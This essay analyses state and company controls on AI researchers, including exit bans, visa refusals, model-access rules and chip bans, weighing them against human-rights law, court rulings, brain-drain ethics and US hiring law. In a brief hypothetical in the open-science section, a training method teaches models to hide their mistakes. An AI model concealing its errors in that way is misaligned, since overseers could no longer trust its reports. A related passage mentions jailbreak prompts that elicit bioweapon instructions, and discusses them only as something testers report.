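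The figures for code support the same conclusion. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecasts imply that models can handle tasks 33 times as long as they do in practice at OpenAI and 41 times as long as they do at Google. Chinese companies also have weaker models, so agents presumably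 do less of their research, and losing people would still set them back more than it would Anthropic.

The assumption that agents can do any task is the most likely to be wrong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest tests of public models, which included work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. They are much stronger at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones.

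If agents write code but people still have to decide what is worth trying, then more agents make those people more valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this as one of several possible bottlenecks. When agents can help with only part of the research process, adding more of them achieves less and less. The same formula can show the effect by comparing two cases. In the first, people and agents combine into research labour with an elasticity of 0.5, so that each depends on the other. In the second, agents can do everything. In both cases, people and agents start out equal, $s = 1$ between labour and compute, and the country loses 20 percent of its people.

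| | Agents can do any task | Agents and people do different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at their starting number | 5.1% of output lost | 5.7% of output lost |
| Four times as many agents | 2.0% of output lost | 8.7% of output lost |

So automation could weaken controls on people or strengthen them, depending on which tasks remain. Most likely it will strengthen them first and then weaken them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, a shrinking share of which only humans can do. While that share is still substantial, cheap agents do the rest, and the pace of research depends on the remaining people. Once the share is close to zero, losing people hardly slows research.

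Agents are quickly taking over coding from people, but not the choice of research direction. Controls that affect large numbers of capable engineers, such as visa limits and bans on foreign staff, are therefore probably becoming less effective at slowing a rival. Keeping or losing the few people with excellent research judgement probably matters more than it did three years ago. This favours lists of specific people, like the one Chinese officials reportedly keep, over rules that cover a whole nationality, at least if officials know whom to list.

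Leaks follow a similar pattern. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs in a report could help a competitor, so could a conversation with an employee who knows their contents. A competitor with capable agents could act on the information faster because it would need fewer engineers to turn an idea into working code.

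Researchers also lose more from an access rule than they used to. An engineer who can no longer use the company's best model loses the chance to study it, along with agents that may do half of the work. A researcher who leaves for a company with weaker models or fewer chips also loses much of that help immediately. The researcher would still have their judgement, but at a company like Moonshot they would have to compete for a shrinking supply of compute to use it.

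## When a state may restrict researchers: freedom to leave, equal treatment and open science

A control on researchers falls on people with rights of their own, whereas a chip ban falls mainly on companies. International law gives everyone a right to leave any country but no general right to enter a foreign one, so exit bans face a much stricter legal test than visa refusals.

### The right to leave

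Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty in force since 1976, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may limit this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained how to apply these limits in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). A restriction must be capable of achieving its purpose and must be the least intrusive measure that might do so. The harm it causes must be proportionate to the interest it protects. The law must set precise criteria, and officials must give reasons for any restriction. The committee said that a state would fail this test, for example, if it stopped people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

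China signed the Covenant on 5 October 1998 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*) but has not ratified it. The advocacy group Human Rights in China explains that the treaty's specific provisions therefore do not bind China, although a signatory must act in good faith and not defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not enforce its main articles directly in American courts. An AI engineer in either country can use Article 12 mostly as a standard for judging the government, and has little hope of winning a case with it.

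### Rocket engineers before a European court

The European Court of Human Rights enforces an almost identical right under a separate treaty. Its rulings on Russian travel bans are the closest precedents for AI researchers, because many of the people involved had worked on secret military technology.

Arkadiy Bartik worked until August 1996 for a Russian state company that developed rockets. His father fell ill in Germany early the next year, and Bartik applied for a passport to visit him. Officials refused to issue one until 2001 because he had known state secrets. The Russian courts checked only whether the information was still secret. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), examined what the ban achieved and found no link between it and the protection of secrets. In Soviet times the state had also censored letters and forbidden unsupervised contact with foreigners.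 Once Russians could write to foreigners and meet them in Russia, stopping Bartik from visiting his father did very little to protect secrets.

Russia made a stronger argument for the travel ban on Sergey Soltysyak, a retired officer who had known about rocket tests at the Baikonur launch site. He had signed a contract accepting a possible five-year ban and had received 20 percent more pay. The government also argued that foreign spies or terrorists might abduct him. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights called the risk of abduction "mere conjecture" because nobody had assessed it in his case. The contract did not save the ban, because the ban failed to protect the secrets.

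Ten more Russians won their cases at the European Court of Human Rights in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). Several had travelled abroad while they handled secrets and were barred from doing so only after leaving their jobs, when their knowledge was becoming outdated. Igor Boldyrev visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times during his military service. After he left the army, officials refused him a passport, and a Moscow court found that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance". His mother died before the ban ended, and he could not attend her funeral. The judges also doubted that the applicants had freely consented to the restrictions, because their contracts were standard forms they could not change.

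### How the rulings would apply to AI staff

The Russian cases are a strong argument against requiring AI engineers to get approval for holidays and family visits. An engineer at Alibaba could reveal a training method in a video call without leaving Hangzhou. China controls communications more tightly than Russia did in 1997, so its government could claim that a travel ban still prevents leaks that those controls miss. But it would then be using censorship to justify a travel ban, and the European judges asked whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society.

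A ban on permanent emigration is harder to judge. Tacit knowledge spreads best when someone who has it takes a new job, so stopping an engineer from joining a foreign competitor protects more of that knowledge than stopping a holiday abroad. The Russian rulings concerned private travel. In *Soltysyak*, the European Court of Human Rights noted that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine still temporarily restricted emigration by people who had known state secrets, but it did not decide whether those limits were lawful. The UN committee's comment covers emigration as well as short trips, though a state could still try to justify a ban with evidence about a particular person.

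A government that only wants to keep skilled workers has a weaker case, because Article 12 does not list a need for their labour as a reason to stop people leaving. It would have to argue that losing them endangers national security. If that argument covers every good engineer, the exception becomes the rule, which the UN Human Rights Committee warned against.

The reported travel limits on spouses and children are the hardest to defend. Children don't know training secrets, and the committee listed restrictions on family members travelling together among the obstacles that worried it. China's published exit ban in Order No. 841 is easier to defend because it applies only when there has been a violation.

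### Whether a state may keep the people it trained

A government might reply that it paid for the engineer's education and deserves something in return. The philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake debated this claim in a 2015 book, mainly about doctors and nurses who leave poor countries. *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain* (Blake and Brock, 2016) gives the example of Ghana, which trained 250 nurses in 2000 and lost 500 to emigration.

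Brock's strongest premise is that a poor country's government can justify spending scarce taxes on one person's training only if the taxpayers benefit. Nobody has a prior right to that training, so the government may offer it in exchange for some years of service. Kolers's review of the book, *Debating Brain Drain*, explains that Brock worries most about losing the people who build institutions, since a country without working institutions cannot provide justice at all. Brock applies the argument only to states that are poor, legitimate and reasonably responsible, and would let them delay someone's departure by a few years at most.

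Blake starts from the source of a state's authority. A state may govern people because they are in its territory, but this gives it no right to make them remain there. Blake also thinks exit limits are unfair, because everyone has a duty to reduce global injustice and the limits put the burden on people who happened to be born in poor countries. Even a signed promise to stay would not justify holding someone by force. Kolers objects that Blake gives too little weight to the patients who may die while the world looks for a better remedy. (Blake does allow a possible exception in extreme emergencies.)

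The philosopher Joseph Carens, in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, argues that the two do not disagree on any important principle. They would probably reach the same conclusion about AI researchers, at least. China has the world's second-largest economy and trains more AI researchers than any other country, so it does not meet Brock's conditions. An American ban on engineers leaving for Shenzhen would fail for the same reason.

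The China Scholarship Council's requirement that scholars return for two years is closer to what Brock defends. Applicants know the terms beforehand, can refuse the money, and know when the obligation ends. The reported list of AI staff who need travel approval has no published terms and no known end date.

### Entry, and equal treatment afterwards

States have wide discretion over whom they admit. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that even the right to choose a destination depends on the destination country's agreement. So even if Proclamation 10043 is a poor way to choose whom to exclude, it need not violate anyone's right to leave China.

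Once a foreigner lives in a country lawfully, the committee requires the state to justify treating that person differently from citizens in where they may live or travel within the country. This rule does not cover access to an employer's technology, but there are good reasons to ask for a similar justification there. A visa officer usually knows little about a new applicant. An engineer who has worked in San Francisco for six years has a home, perhaps children in school, and six years of conduct that others can examine. Exclusion does more harm to this engineer than to a new applicant, and officials have less excuse for judging the engineer by nationality.

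American law gives foreign workers some protection. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* forbids employers to discriminate in hiring and firing because of national origin, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does the same at larger companies. The U.S. Code section also forbids discrimination because of citizenship status, but this rule protects only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders, so it doesn't cover engineers on temporary visas.

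| Decision by an AI company | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Hires only US citizens, because the job involves export-controlled technology | Unlawful, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it |
| Hires no one on a temporary visa | Usually lawful |
| Hires people of British origin on temporary visas, but refuses people of Chinese origin | Probably unlawful discrimination by national origin |
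| Chooses a citizen over an equally qualified foreigner | Lawful under the citizenship rule |

Title VII has its own security exception, which lets an employer turn away someone who does not meet a national security requirement (*Citizenship requirements*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The requirement must come from a government security programme, so an employer cannot use the exception merely because it feels uneasy about Chinese applicants. A job that needs a security clearance would qualify.

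Companies have often misunderstood how export controls fit with these rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the export regulations contain no hiring requirements. They may require an employer to get a licence, but they do not require it to reserve the job for a citizen.

General Motors paid $365,000 in civil penalties in 2023 over its export checks on new hires. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors*, the company required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work, although export law treats them like citizens.

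In August 2023, the department made a more serious accusation in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring*, alleging that the rocket company had for years wrongly cited export law to justify rejecting refugees and people with asylum. The jobs included cooks and baristas as well as rocket engineers. SpaceX won an order halting the case by arguing that the system of judges hearing it was probably unconstitutional, and the department dropped the complaint in early 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025). The case therefore never established whether SpaceX had discriminated.

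Enforcement also depends on regulators' priorities. The federal employment regulator has recently focused on discrimination against American workers, although its 2016 guidance on national origin remains in effect, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*.

These laws restrict employers, so they would not have stopped the Commerce Department from issuing its June order. Anthropic could cite the order as its defence for blocking staff, but a competitor that stopped hiring green-card holders because it feared a similar order would have no such defence.

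### The case for judging by nationality, and the replies

The best argument for restricting researchers by nationality is that a foreign government may have power over its citizens wherever they live. Officials in China can question the parents of a Chinese engineer in California or threaten her brother's job, even if she is loyal to her employer. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends abroad, but a citizen who hopes to go home has reason to worry about refusing. A company cannot easily find out about such threats, but it can quickly check an employee's nationality.

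Nationality is a poor guide to who is under pressure. A Chinese citizen whose close relatives all live in Vancouver may be harder to threaten than an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai. Foreign governments also recruit people with no family ties to their countries. Some incidents in the CSIS survey of Chinese espionage involved Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

Even if nationality does predict risk, a rule that excludes people by nationality will exclude mostly innocent people. Suppose that one in 5,000 engineers would pass secrets to a foreign government, and that the rate among Chinese citizens is five times as high. A rule against hiring Chinese citizens would then exclude 999 harmless engineers for every one who would leak. Each of those harmless engineers would lose a career because of what the Chinese government might do to them, and some would take their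 skills to a competitor in China.

Just Security argues that an individual's contacts and conduct should decide most cases. This is fairer than a nationality rule and catches people that such a rule misses. But questions about relatives in China mostly affect people of Chinese descent, including American citizens whom a nationality rule would not affect. Investigators can also miss a threat that an employee is too frightened to report. These are good reasons to ask such questions only of the few people who can copy model weights or know the most valuable training methods, and to let them explain their answers.

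A nationality rule is easiest to defend in a short emergency. If a company discovers that a foreign intelligence service is pressuring several of its engineers, it may need to suspend access before it can investigate each person. But the suspension needs an end date, and the company should restore engineers' access once it has cleared them.

### Open research and the duty of care

Researchers also have an interest in sharing their work across borders. China has ratified a second UN treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, according to Human Rights in China. Its parties undertake to respect the freedom needed for scientific research and recognise the benefits of international scientific contact. The United States has signed but not ratified this treaty, though it has ratified the first one, which China has not.

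Neither covenant entitles a researcher to publish an employer's secrets. An engineer who agrees to keep a training method confidential accepts an ordinary condition of the job. Government limits on university research need a stronger justification. In 1985 President Reagan adopted the principle that federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Under the same policy, the government should classify work that needs protection. Classification is fairer than restricting researchers by nationality because it depends on the content of the work, and researchers can know about it before they start.

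Scientists may also owe a duty of care to people their work could hurt. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a biological weapon, she should tell the developer and keep the prompt from the public. This duty is the same whether the person who might misuse the prompt is Chinese or American, so it does not support a nationality rule.

Safety can require researchers to share information abroad. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. American developers who use the method need the warning as much as Chinese ones do. But the engineer may hesitate to call them, because Song and Guan advise Chinese companies to check whether even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology. Governments could reduce this problem by exempting safety warnings from the controls, though people can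 sometimes also use a good description of a fault to build a better model.

Voluntary secrecy is hard to maintain when others are free to publish. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad not to publish experiments that might lead to a nuclear chain reaction, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. American physicists later stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed their silence and took it as a sign that the United States was working on a bomb.

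### One test for four measures

The UN committee's test is legally binding only for the freedoms in Article 12, but its questions also help in judging other controls. The table applies them to China's published exit ban, Proclamation 10043, the June order on Anthropic's models and American limits on advanced chips.

| | Exit ban | Visa refusal | Access rule | Chip ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it serve its purpose? | It keeps the person in the country, but information can still leave | Partly, if the applicant works for a foreign military | Yes for model weights, barely for a jailbreak | Probably, for slowing a rival |
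| Is there a less intrusive option? | Prosecution for the breach, or a short ban with a fixed end | Checks on current ties and the planned research | Limits on weights, with individual vetting | Limits on large clusters only |
| Who bears the burden? | The engineer and relatives abroad | The applicant and the American laboratory | Foreign staff, their employer and customers | Chip sellers, data centres and foreign users |
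| Can they appeal? | Yes on paper, but officials may withhold notice | Rarely, since American courts almost never review a visa refusal | The company can sue, but an engineer apparently has nothing to appeal | The seller can appeal within the Commerce Department |

An exit ban is the restriction that does the most harm to the person it covers, because it keeps them out of every other country, while someone refused entry to one country can try another. A ban could still pass the test if officials proved a serious breach, set an end date and let a court examine their evidence. Order No. 841 allows bans that meet none of these conditions.

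Visa refusals are easiest to justify for serving military researchers and much harder to justify for applicants whose only tie is an old degree. Because courts do not review these refusals, it is more important that the criteria are precise.

An access rule can be the least intrusive way to protect a secret, since the engineer keeps the job and can still leave it. The June order went much further because it covered ordinary use of the two models as well as access to their weights.

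A chip ban usually does less harm to any one person than a restriction on researchers does, but it affects far more people. A Chinese hospital, for example, may be unable to rent enough computing power to analyse its scans, and its patients cannot appeal to anyone in Washington. A threshold that applies only to very large clusters spares most such users, so it is easier to defend than a ban on every advanced chip.

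Broad controls on people are harder to justify as necessary if a government can slow a rival by using chip controls to limit its computing power, which is less intrusive than refusing thousands of students or holding engineers at the border. But a chip ban cannot stop an employee from copying model weights or describing a secret training method to a competitor, so there is still a case for narrow limits on who can access those weights and methods.
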